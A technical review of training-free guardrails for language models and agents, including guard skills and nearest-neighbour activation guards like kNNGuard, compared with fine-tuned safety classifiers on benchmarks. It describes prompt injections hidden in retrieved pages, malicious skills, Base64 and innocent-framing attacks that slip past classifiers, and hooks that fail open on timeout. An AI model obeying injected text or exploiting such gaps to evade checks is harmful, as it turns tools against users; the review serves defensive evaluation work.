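# Guardrails for language models that need no training, including those written as skills, compared with fine-tuned safety classifiers

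## What guardrails, training and skills mean here

A guardrail is a check around a language model that blocks, changes or flags what goes into the model, what comes out of it, or what it does. Companies that run chatbots use guardrails to stop requests for help with weapons, or replies that leak a customer's data. Agents are language models connected to tools such as a command line, a file system or an email account. The stakes are higher with agents because they can take harmful actions, such as deleting a folder, as well as produce bad text.

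The usual guardrail is a second language model that has been fine-tuned, which means trained further on a chosen set of examples. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A fine-tuned safety classifier is trained on texts labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and labels each new text the same way. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes one example, Llama Guard, which Meta made by fine-tuning its Llama-2-7B model.

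Other guardrails need no fine-tuning. A deployer (the person or company that puts a model to use) can write a list of forbidden commands, ask a general model whether a message breaks a policy, compare the message with stored examples, or write safety instructions as a "skill", a folder of text that an agent loads when a task calls for it. The appeal is mostly practical. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) points out that many teams can't change the model's weights, because they rent the model as a managed service or because internal rules forbid it. Teams that can retrain a classifier must collect new data and do so again whenever the policy changes, according to *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026). A written rule takes a minute to edit, but it is harder to tell how much accuracy the deployer gives up for that convenience.

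### Where a guardrail sits and what it can do

*Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, lists five positions for guardrails, or rails. Input rails check the user's message before the model receives it. Retrieval rails check documents the system fetches to help it answer. Dialog rails steer a conversation over several turns, execution rails check tool calls and their results, and output rails check the reply before the user gets it.

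Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds. An input check examines the customer's message, a retrieval check examines the help articles the agent retrieves, and an output check looks for another customer's address in the reply. Only a check on the tool call can compare the refund with the order before the money is sent.

Names for guardrails vary between authors. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) counts checks on shell commands and file operations as output guardrails, because the model produces them. A product with "output guardrails" may therefore check replies, actions or both.

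Retrieved material needs its own check because it can contain prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to divert a model from its user's task. A web page might contain a line that tells the agent to forward the user's inbox. A check on the user's message alone would miss this because that message is harmless. In March 2026, the software company Red Hat compared the problem with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Database programmers can use prepared statements to keep commands and data separate. Language models have no reliable equivalent, so Red Hat treats guardrails as a way to reduce the risk rather than eliminate it.

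The simplest verdicts are allow and block. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) criticises earlier agent guards for offering only these two, because the user must then decide every case that a yes or no can't settle. Its own guard has three verdicts (execute, ask, refuse) to keep asking separate from refusing.

A guardrail can also rewrite the content it checks. According to NVIDIA, an input rail in NeMo Guardrails can mask personal data or rephrase a message. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports "hooks", small programs that run at fixed moments in a session. A hook that runs before a tool call can allow the call, deny it, ask the user, defer it or change its arguments. If several hooks disagree, "deny" takes precedence. A hook that runs after the call can replace the result before the model reads it, but this doesn't reverse what the command has already done, such as deleting a file.

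A guardrail can block an action without ending the task. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a general model with a safety prompt, returns a short reason with each block so that the agent can propose something else. If no proposal passes within a fixed budget, the task ends and counts as a failure. The rule-based guardrail in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) works in much the same way, and after the last failed retry it alerts a human and hands over the full history. SkillSonar, a guardrail written as a skill in *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), can likewise narrow or replan an action or ask for confirmation.

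Coding agents already do a good deal of this without a safety classifier. Kim et al. examined three of them:

- Codex (version 0.53.0) runs shell commands in a sandbox with no network access, and asks the user before a command may run outside it.
- Gemini CLI (version 0.13.0) keeps lists of allowed and denied commands and asks about anything on neither list.
- OpenHands (version 0.59.0) has the agent's own model attach a risk score to each tool call, and high-risk calls wait for the user's consent.

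Asking for approval has a drawback too. Kim et al. warn that it can cause decision fatigue, so somebody who has approved thirty harmless commands may not read the next one.

If a guardrail itself fails, it may let through the prompt it was meant to check. In Claude Code, a hook that checks the user's prompt has 30 seconds to finish by default. If an ordinary command hook takes longer, Claude Code discards its result and lets the prompt through, unless the deployer has set the hook to block on failure. Engineers call this failing open, and it is easy to miss when the guardrail works well in testing.

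### Three senses of "no training"

"Training-free" can mean that the deployer updates no weights, that the guardrail uses no labelled examples, or that nobody has tuned its text against test results. A guardrail can meet one of these conditions and fail the others.

The condition about weights defines a zero-training guardrail. Llama Guard belongs with the fine-tuned classifiers whoever runs it, because Meta updated its weights specifically for guarding. Read literally, the condition would include a downloaded copy, since the deployer only runs it.

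Needing no labelled examples is a stricter requirement than needing no training. Some guardrails use nearest-neighbour search. They store labelled examples, find the few most similar to a new prompt, and use their labels to classify it. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* describes versions that compare a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. These versions don't train even a small classifier on top, but someone still has to collect and label the examples.

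The least visible way to prepare a guardrail is to tune its text. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* keeps the model frozen and runs an automated search over safety prompts and filter settings, using the same software that engineers use to tune other machine-learning systems. Yang and colleagues also updated no weights, but they used an automated search to rewrite SkillSonar's instructions based on 95 attack instances and 11 benign tasks. This is still learning from data, although what is learned is stored as English sentences. As with other learned systems, results will look better on attacks that resemble the tuning set than on unfamiliar ones.

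| Guardrail | Weights updated for guarding | Labelled examples used | Text tuned by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written list of commands | No | No | No |
| General model with a hand-written policy | No | No | No |
| Nearest-neighbour search | No | Yes | No |
| SkillSonar | No | Yes | Yes |
| Llama Guard | Yes | Yes | Not needed |

A single toolkit can include both guardrails that need no training and fine-tuned classifiers. NVIDIA lists two kinds of check in NeMo Guardrails: self-checks, in which a general model judges the text, and safety models that NVIDIA trained. One company running the toolkit may therefore use a fine-tuned classifier while another doesn't. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* groups NeMo Guardrails with fine-tuned models, as if all of them were supervised classifiers.

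A guardrail that needs no training still runs on a general model that has been trained extensively, often with safety as one of the aims. *AgentTrust* (2026) mentions two methods that build safety into the agent itself: Constitutional AI, which trains a model against written principles, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it on people's ratings of its answers. *AdaGuard* (2026) words the distinction most carefully, describing the general models in its comparison as having "no guardrail-specific fine-tuning". A prompted judge (a general model prompted to check whether a text breaks a given policy) draws on safety training that its maker has already done.

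This makes it harder to measure the effect of any guardrail inside an agent. When an agent with safety instructions refuses to leak a password, the instructions may have caused the refusal, or the agent might have refused anyway. A fair test runs the same model with and without the guardrail. Yang and colleagues also have their evaluator record, for each blocked attack, whether the guard, the agent's own refusal or both stopped it.

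### How an agent loads a skill

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025. Its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) defines a skill as a folder that contains a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold reference documents and scripts, which are small programs the agent can run. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025, and other companies' agents have since adopted it, according to the standard's website, Agent Skills.

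The agent doesn't read the whole folder at the start. Loading happens in stages, which Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the current documentation, sets out with their costs in tokens (the word fragments in which models process text):

1. At startup, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model always has before it. This costs about 100 tokens per skill.
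2. When a request matches a description, the agent opens SKILL.md and reads the instructions, which should come to fewer than 5,000 tokens.
3. The agent opens further files only when the instructions refer to them and the task requires it. If it runs a script, only the script's output enters the model's context (the text it can draw on at that moment), and the code stays outside.

In Anthropic's example of a skill for PDF files, an agent summarising a PDF reads the main instructions but doesn't open the separate file on filling in forms. Agent Skills' *Specification* limits a skill's description to 1,024 characters, so everything the agent uses to decide whether to open the skill has to fit in a short paragraph.

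That design suits a PDF skill better than a guard skill, whose instructions tell the agent how to check its own actions for safety. Suppose a guard skill's description is "Use before deleting files or sending messages", and a user asks for a summary of some reports. The request doesn't match the description, so if one of the reports contains a prompt injection, the agent may act on it without having read the safety instructions. Yang and colleagues argue that safety skills in general are easy to overlook because they bear on almost every task. They propose explicit invocation, a standing instruction that makes the agent consult the guard skill before it acts.

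Explicitly invoking a guard skill puts its text in the agent's context, but the agent must still apply it. This is the main difference between a guard skill and a hook, which Claude Code runs outside the model on every matching tool call, whatever the model has just read. A guard skill relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead. However, it requires no change to the agent's software, and anyone who can read English can inspect and edit it.

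One field in the skill format, "allowed-tools", sounds like an enforcement mechanism, and Red Hat recommends it for limiting which tools an agent can use. The specification describes the listed tools as "pre-approved to run" and marks the field as experimental. Pre-approval lets the agent use those tools without asking the user, but it doesn't obviously block other tools, so a deployer should test how a given agent handles the field before relying on it.

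Skills can also be used for attacks, since a malicious one can direct the agent to run harmful code or leak data. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from sources they trust and to audit the rest file by file. An outside guardrail can help when a skill is loaded. In Google Cloud's agent kit, loading a skill is a tool call, so a written policy can block it. Google gives the example of a policy that blocks an email-sending skill in any session where the agent has already read web pages or incoming mail.

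### How to score a guardrail

Tests on labelled prompts sort every verdict into one of four counts. True positives (TP) are harmful items that the guardrail flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful items that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it lets through. The common metrics follow from these:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct.
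- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the guardrail catches.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low.

Many guardrails produce a score, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harm and raises more false alarms. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives a curve, and AUROC is the area under it:

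AUROC = P(harmful item scores higher than harmless item) + ½ × P(the two scores tie)

Both items are random draws from their groups. A guardrail that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Trials with running agents use a different measure, the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = attacks after which the unsafe behaviour occurred / attacks attempted

The attack success rate (ASR) can be lower than 1 minus recall, because an attack that the guardrail misses can still fail if the model refuses or makes a mistake carrying it out. ASR should be reported with a measure of how well the agent does ordinary tasks, since an agent that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

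The rarity of harmful requests affects these numbers more than most people expect. In an invented example, a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful, and its guardrail has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |

Precision is 900 / 5,850, or about 15%, so more than five of every six alarms are false. F1 is 0.26. On a benchmark with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, the same guardrail catches 900 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones, which raises precision to 95% and F1 to 0.92. Precision and F1 depend on the mix of prompts, unlike recall, false-positive rate and AUROC, so F1 from a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to the alarms a real service will see.

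At the same recall, this service would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9% for even half of its alarms to be correct. Recall at a strict false-positive rate is therefore more useful to a deployer than an average over all thresholds. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared guards on this measure and found a difference between a small classifier and a reasoning guard that was no more accurate overall.

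False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because a guardrail can raise one at each action. If a harmless task takes 20 actions, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of such tasks will have at least one.

### What "very low compute" can mean

The phrase may mean that there is no training run, which would normally need GPUs, the processors companies use to train large models. In that sense, every zero-training guardrail qualifies, and so does a ready-made classifier if its published policy suits the deployer.

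It may instead mean that the guardrail keeps no second model in memory. Many guardrails that need no training do keep one. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compared four designs, including a fine-tuned classifier, and chose a general model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to check both inputs and outputs. That model takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes for each of its roughly 30 billion weights. A guard skill uses the model that is already running, and a list of forbidden commands uses no model.

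It may also mean adding few tokens to each request, and a guard skill can do badly by that measure. Its instructions can put as many as 5,000 tokens into the context before the agent has checked anything, and the checks themselves use more. Na's small classifier, by contrast, returns a label without writing out any reasoning, and Na has in mind devices such as robots, which need a light, fast guardrail. A fine-tuned classifier can thus take more resources to prepare than a guard skill but fewer to run, so any formula for total resource use has to count preparation as well as the time and tokens of each request.

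## Benchmark tests of fine-tuned safety classifiers

Fine-tuned safety classifiers are the usual baseline for guardrails that need no training. Several that appeared in 2026 have fewer than half a billion parameters, so the classifiers' reputation for needing a lot of compute no longer fits all of them. It was fair in 2023, when the best-known one had 7 billion.

### How fine-tuning makes a safety classifier

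*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set out a method that many later classifiers follow. It begins with a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm the classifier should recognise, which in this case has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Written guidelines explain what counts as unsafe in each category. For example, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, even a supportive reply counts as unsafe unless it points to health resources.

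To get labelled examples, the team then took opening messages from an Anthropic dataset and had one of Meta's Llama models write replies, some cooperative and some refusals. In-house experts labelled each message and each reply as safe or unsafe and gave it a category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters for training and the rest for testing. The categories were uneven in size, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and only 89 about self-harm.

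Each training item combines the guidelines, a conversation, an instruction to judge either the user or the model, and the required output format. Fine-tuning on these items makes the classifier more likely to write the correct verdict. Training took 500 steps on one machine with eight GPUs.

Llama Guard first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, and follows "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score. The deployer sets a threshold on that score.

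Meta has since released Llama Guard 2 (8 billion parameters, 2024), Llama Guard 3 (1 billion and 8 billion, 2024) and Llama Guard 4 (12 billion, 2025), as listed in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models. Llama Guard 2 adopted a longer list of harms in line with guidelines from the industry consortium MLCommons, according to *ExpGuard*. Llama Guard 4 also accepts images. Meta made it by pruning (removing parts of) a larger model and then training what was left, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic.

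Training sets for safety classifiers have grown faster than the classifiers themselves. YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 classifier listed in *TRACE*, was trained on 2.8 million samples, about 200 times as many as the first Llama Guard.

A newer or larger classifier doesn't necessarily score higher. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 82.5 for Llama Guard 4 on five sets of prompts, below the 88.0 of WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier from 2024. Some of that gap may come from differences in how each benchmark defines harmful content. Inan and colleagues warned in 2023 that these differences make fair comparisons difficult.

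### Whether a guard needs to reason

Llama Guard is a decoder, a model that generates text one token at a time, as chatbots do. Some newer guards, such as GuardReasoner, are decoders that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A third design uses an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and scores each label in a single pass, without generating any text.

Reasoning guards are meant to make better decisions by thinking step by step. Earlier comparisons couldn't show whether they do, because the guards also differed in size, architecture and training data. In June 2026, Na isolated the effect of reasoning using GuardReasoner's training set, which has 127,465 examples, each with a verdict and a written explanation. Na fine-tuned one version of the same model on explanations plus verdicts and another on verdicts alone, using three random seeds for each.

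| Model | Parameters | F1 with reasoning | F1 with label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (decoder) | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base (encoder and decoder) | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (encoder) | 395 million | not applicable | 82.90 |

Reasoning made no difference in the Llama comparison, which is the most important one. It lowered T5's score by about seven points, but Na treats this only as supporting evidence because T5 may be bad at writing long verdicts.

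The encoder in the last row is LeanGuard, which Na released publicly. Its F1 averages 82.90 (± 0.26 across seeds) over three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. The published GuardReasoner models, which had an extra stage of training, scored 82.05 with 1 billion parameters and 82.50 with 3 billion. LeanGuard's narrow lead is weak evidence about reasoning, because ModernBERT also had newer general training. Na claims only that a small encoder is good enough.

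Reasoning didn't help because the guard had usually settled on a verdict before it wrote its explanation. When Na had the guard write several new explanations for each input and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. The guard's internal state also indicated "harmful" about as strongly near the start of an explanation as at the end. Current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, and Na expects it to help more with policies that take several steps to apply. A written explanation is still useful to someone auditing the decision.

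Na estimates that LeanGuard reduces inference compute by a factor of about 100, based on multiplying the number of tokens in the explanation by the ratio of the two models' sizes. This formula counts a full pass over the input for every token written. Ordinary inference software stores intermediate results to avoid that repetition, so the real reduction in arithmetic is probably much smaller. A rough count gives a factor of about four for a 512-token input and a 100-token explanation. The reduction in time could still be large, because a decoder has to write the explanation one token at a time.

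The two guards differ most clearly when few false positives are allowed. With thresholds that wrongly flag 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard catches 44.8% of harmful ones and the reasoning guard catches 10.1%. Na attributes this to the reasoning guard's scores, which bunch near 0 and 1 and leave few useful places to set a threshold. In a service with 1,000 harmful requests among 100,000, LeanGuard would catch 448 and the reasoning guard 101, each with 990 false alarms. LeanGuard would therefore miss more than half of the harmful requests, despite its average F1 of 83.

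LeanGuard also performs well without its full training corpus. It reached an F1 of 81.43 with a quarter of the examples, about 32,000. With 30% of the training labels deliberately corrupted, it still reached 80.56. A team retraining it for a new policy could therefore start with a fairly small dataset that contains some wrong labels, at least if the policy is as easy to learn as the ones in these benchmarks.

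### Smaller classifiers and add-on heads

GLiGuard is another small encoder, with 0.3 billion parameters, but the deployer lists its tasks and labels in the input, before the text to be checked. The model scores them all in one pass. It can check whether a prompt or response is safe, whether a response is a refusal, which of 14 kinds of harm are present, and which of 11 jailbreak strategies (ways of getting round a model's safety training) a prompt uses.

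Zaratiana and colleagues report that a small encoder achieved an average F1 of 87.7 on prompts, against 89.4 for the best of six larger classifiers, and 82.7 on responses, against 84.1. The encoder processed a 64-token text in 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for an 8-billion-parameter decoder. *Opir* (2026), which presents a competing classifier, argues that small encoders of this kind give up coverage and accuracy for speed.

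The accuracy comparison may also be uneven. Zaratiana and colleagues describe their figures as macro-averaged F1, which normally averages the scores for the harmful and harmless classes, but their figures for WildGuard match the ones Na gives for the harmful class alone. If GLiGuard's own scores average both classes, they are not directly comparable with WildGuard's. GLiGuard's largest lead, 84.5 against 70.5 for the next-best guard on the SafeRLHF set, deserves particular caution.

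GLiGuard compared worst with other classifiers on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless items written to resemble harmful ones. It scored 74.3, while WildGuard scored 94.7. On other benchmarks, it flagged a question about asking someone on a date as sexual content. Some of its apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. One benchmark labels "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" as safe, and another item, "Yes, that is the one", is labelled unsafe because the annotator could see the rest of the conversation. Differences of a point or two between classifiers mean little when the labels contain errors like these.

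Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, train even less of the system. They leave a 33-million-parameter embedding model unchanged, or "frozen", and use it to turn each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then train an ordinary statistical classifier on those lists, using 26,000 labelled prompts. (Nearest-neighbour guardrails such as kNNGuard skip even this step.)

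The most accurate of the seven classifiers had a recall of 95.9% and a precision of 95.2%. Its median time for a whole request was 53 milliseconds on a modest GPU, and its 99th percentile was 464 milliseconds, though the latter is a rough estimate because it comes from only 100 prompts. The 37.6-millisecond latency that the abstract reports alongside the 95.9% recall is for a different classifier and omits some of the overhead.

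Reflex-Guard's results on disguised attacks varied widely. It caught all 100 attacks written in Base64, a common text encoding, when a preprocessing rule decoded them first, but recall fell to 7% without that rule. It missed all 60 prompts that hid a harmful request behind an innocent framing such as research, until Ahmed and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03.

The preprint reports no false alarms at the lower threshold, which is hard to believe. It states that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, but its precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25 implies more than 100 false alarms among the 2,000 harmless test prompts. All the harmless prompts in training and testing came from one dataset, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that dataset's style. The preprint also has placeholder text for the author biographies. The design is plausible, but the classifier's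 accuracy needs an independent test.

Freezing a model can also reduce the training needed to cover a new kind of harm. In *SingGuard-NSFA*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe a guard from the Chinese company Ant Group against threats to agents, such as prompt injection, data theft and dangerous tool use. They first fine-tuned models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters on about 1.2 million synthetic examples. They then froze each model and attached "heads", small networks with a single hidden layer of 64 units. Each head uses the model's internal representation of the text to score one kind of risk, so another risk can be covered by training a new head without changing the existing ones.

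The heads were almost as accurate as written reasoning. On test messages to agents, the 9-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 96.36 with the heads and 96.95 with written reasoning. Across the four model sizes, the heads took 45 to 57 milliseconds, while written reasoning took 3.6 to 7.2 seconds. Li and colleagues also trained a head for ordinary harmful content, which the guard didn't originally cover, and it scored within a point of the best of 13 other models.

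Applying the same method to Llama Guard 3, by freezing it and adding heads for agent threats, raised F1 on messages to agents from 67.7 to 85.2 and recall from 52.5% to 94.1%. Those figures imply that precision fell from 95% to about 78%, so the upgraded guard would raise many more false alarms.

Limited computing resources at run time don't rule out a trained classifier. At two bytes per weight, LeanGuard needs about 0.8 gigabytes of memory, while the general model that *Persona Guardrail* uses as a judge needs about 60. The case for guardrails that need no training is stronger when the deployer has no labelled examples or changes the policy often.

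### New policies, other languages and running agents

None of Llama Guard's original six categories would cover a bank that wants its chatbot to refuse investment advice. Inan and colleagues had some success with writing new categories into the model's input, optionally with two to four examples of each. Used this way, a fine-tuned classifier works much like a prompted judge. To prepare the model for this, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from the guidelines during training and changed the correct verdict to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply the guidelines it was given.

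It is unclear how well fine-tuned classifiers apply unusual policies. *TRACE* lists every version of Llama Guard as lacking support for custom risk categories, though this may mean only that Meta doesn't offer it as a feature. Other developers train guards specifically to apply policies supplied by the user. *UniGuard* (2026) includes two of these, PolicyGuard and DynaGuard, in its comparison, but it reduces differing label sets to "safe" or "unsafe" before calculating F1, so the score doesn't measure whether a guard identified the right rule.

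A classifier can be better at detecting threats than at identifying their type. On examples that Li and colleagues adapted from other researchers' agent benchmarks, their largest model scored 91.3 for telling safe from unsafe, but its average F1 for naming the type of threat was 76.2, even after they left out one type that had only two examples.

The effect of language on a classifier's accuracy is harder to isolate. Li and colleagues built a test in 133 languages, mostly by machine translation, and several well-known classifiers did badly on messages to agents. WildGuard, which supports only English, caught 52% of the harmful messages, while Qwen3Guard, which supports 119 languages, caught 48%. The unfamiliar kind of harm probably explains more of these failures than the languages do, but the test changes both at once. Reflex-Guard's results don't isolate the effect of language either, because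 Ahmed and colleagues mixed Bengali prompts into their test set without reporting a separate score for them. A deployer who serves Bengali speakers would have to run their own test.

Classifiers trained on harmful content can also miss dangerous instructions to an agent. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 88.7 on the prompt benchmarks that Zaratiana and colleagues use, but only 64.3 on Li and colleagues' messages to agents. A request to read a configuration file and send it to a web address contains no hateful or violent language, so a content classifier has little evidence that the request is dangerous.

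AgentDoG, a guard designed to examine the full record of an agent's actions, also did poorly on the same single messages, scoring 54.3. SingGuard-NSFA does better on them, but it examines one message or reply at a time and can't detect an attack that builds up over several turns. Li and colleagues also wrote the taxonomy, the training data and two of the three benchmarks, and they acknowledge that this may inflate their results.

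On the third benchmark, which uses examples from other researchers, a high F1 score can hide many false alarms. The benchmark has 2,315 harmful items and 1,120 harmless ones, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 80.5. AgentDoG 1.5 scored 84.7, but its precision and recall imply that it flagged nearly three quarters of the harmless items. The largest SingGuard-NSFA model scored 91.3 and flagged about a third of them. Ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms, since these harmless items came from attack benchmarks.

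The same benchmark makes the attacks easier to find than they would be in practice. Li and colleagues removed the surrounding tool output and gave the guards only the injected instructions. In a real session, the guard would have to find the injected sentence in a long web page or email thread.

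## Benchmark tests of guardrails that compare a prompt with stored examples

A deployer with a hundred labelled prompts can use k-nearest-neighbour classification (kNN), which needs no training. It finds the k stored examples most similar to a new prompt and gives the prompt their most common label. If k is 5 and four of the five nearest examples are unsafe, kNN classifies the new prompt as unsafe. The deployer can change the policy by adding, removing or relabelling examples.

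### Embeddings and hidden activations

The accuracy of these guardrails depends on how they measure similarity. They turn each prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and treat two prompts as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Counting shared words won't work, because "How do I kill a frozen Python process?" shares more words with a question about murder than with "My script has hung".

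The vectors can come from an embedding model, such as the one in Reflex-Guard, that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. They can also be a general language model's hidden activations, or hidden states, which are the lists of numbers, often thousands long, that each layer of the model computes for each token. The last token's activations can depend on the whole prompt. If the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests at any layer, a guardrail may be able to detect this before the model writes anything.

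### How kNNGuard scores a prompt

The guardrail in *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) uses both kinds of vector. Garraghan is chief executive of the security company Mindgard, according to Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*. Mindgard promotes the method on its website (Mindgard, *kNNGuard*, 2026), so it has an interest in the results.

The deployer first builds a bank of 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts for one domain. For a coding assistant, "safe" may mean "about programming". The guardrail runs each prompt through an ordinary language model, preceded by a short instruction to sort prompts into on-topic and off-topic. Mindgard describes this instruction as optional. The guardrail reads the last token's activations at nine evenly spaced layers, without having the model write an answer, and stores them with the prompt's label.

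A new prompt goes through the same model. Niccolò Ronchetti, who later tested the method in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out the calculation that follows:

1. Standardise the activations. At each layer, every number h becomes z = (h − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are that number's mean and standard deviation across the bank.
2. Measure the distance to each stored example: d = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two standardised vectors. The distance is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.
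3. Let the 13 nearest examples vote, with closer ones counting for more. The layer's score is s = Σ(y / d) / Σ(1 / d), where y is 1 for an unsafe example and 0 for a safe one.
4. Average the layers' scores, giving more weight to layers that separate the two classes well. A layer's separation J is the squared distance between the average safe and average unsafe vectors, divided by the spread within the two classes. Its weight is exp(J) / Σ exp(J), and the weighted average is the activation score.
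5. Repeat the vote with vectors from a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to get an embedding score.
6. Fuse the two scores. The confidence of each is c = |s − 0.5|. If the confidences differ by more than 0.1, use the more confident score alone. Otherwise, use (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂) / (c₁ + c₂).
7. Block the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold.

This invented example uses three neighbours instead of 13 and two layers instead of nine. The prompt is the question about killing a frozen Python process.

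| Vectors compared | Nearest examples and their distances | Vote weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | safe 0.20, safe 0.40, unsafe 0.50 | 5, 2.5, 2 | 2 / 9.5 = 0.21 |
| Layer B | safe 0.25, unsafe 0.50, unsafe 0.50 | 4, 2, 2 | 4 / 8 = 0.50 |
| Embedding | unsafe 0.20, unsafe 0.25, safe 0.50 | 5, 4, 2 | 9 / 11 = 0.82 |

If J is 1.0 for layer A and 0.5 for layer B, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38, and the activation score is 0.62 × 0.21 + 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.32. The confidences are 0.18 for the activations and 0.32 for the embedding. Because they differ by 0.14, the guardrail uses only the embedding score of 0.82 and blocks a harmless question. If the embedding score had been 0.65, the guardrail would have blended the two scores into 0.47 and let the question through at a threshold of 0.5.

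"Confidence" here means only that the neighbours agree with one another. The embedding's neighbours can agree just because they all contain the word "kill", and the fusion rule treats that the same as agreement for a good reason. The voting rule makes individual mistakes easy to correct. When a prompt is nearly identical to a stored example, the distance between them is close to 0 and the example gets a huge weight, so adding a missed attack to the bank should allow the guardrail to catch that attack and close paraphrases of it.

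### kNNGuard's results in six domains

Abdelfattah and colleagues tested kNNGuard on coding instructions, coding outputs, medical prompts, general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection. In their abstract, they describe its F1 as "competitive or superior" to that of fine-tuned guards. Mindgard's article reports that kNNGuard had the highest average of the guards tested, and compares its averages with those of two NVIDIA classifiers. The error column adds the false-positive rate to the share of harmful items missed, so random guessing would total 100.

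| Guard | Average F1 | Total error | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 87.4 | 26.3 | 47 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 | 82.7 | 44.2 | 126 ms |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 79.2 | 35.9 | 455 ms |

kNNGuard's average hides a wide gap between domains. Its F1 was 99.1 on coding instructions, 99.3 on coding outputs and 95.3 on medical prompts, and it wrongly flagged at most 0.9% of the permitted prompts in each. If 87.4 is a simple mean of six scores, the other three domains must average about 77. The same arithmetic puts their total error at around 50, which could mean missing 30% of attacks while flagging 20% of harmless prompts.

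Mindgard scored Nemotron Safety Guard only on the safety domains it was built for and warns that such results aren't fully comparable. Even so, Nemotron's 79.2 and 35.9 look at least as good as kNNGuard's 77 and 50 on similar material. kNNGuard's lead seems to come from telling programming and medical questions apart from other topics, which is useful but easier than recognising a deliberately disguised attack. Mindgard acknowledges that the security domains were harder and argues that kNNGuard balanced the two kinds of error more evenly there, while rivals did well on one and badly on the other.

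The claims that kNNGuard is 2.7 times faster than Topic Guard and nearly 10 times faster than Safety Guard come from the table's timings, but neither of those guards is a particularly fast classifier. GLiGuard and SingGuard-NSFA's heads, which are both trained, took 26 to 57 milliseconds. The hardware differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the guards, but they suggest that kNNGuard is fast because it reads a model's activations in a single pass, which a trained classifier can also do.

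kNNGuard's advantage in preparation time is clearer. Fine-tuning its base model on the full 13,854 prompts took 6.97 hours using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Building a bank from the same prompts took 6.89 minutes, about 60 times faster. Building the 100-prompt bank took 7.95 seconds. These times don't include choosing and labeling the examples, which people still have to do and which, even for 100 prompts, will take far longer than building the bank.

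### What goes wrong with long prompts

Ronchetti kept the original settings and ran kNNGuard on two general models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, each with about 4 billion parameters. One test was Aegis 2.0, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that Abdelfattah and colleagues had also used. The other was HaluBench, in which the guardrail is given a passage, a question and an answer, and must flag answers that the passage doesn't support. The bank held only examples of up to 256 tokens. The scores are AUROC averaged over the two models, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

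| Test | Score used | Up to 256 tokens | 257–1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Activations | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Harmful content | Fused | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
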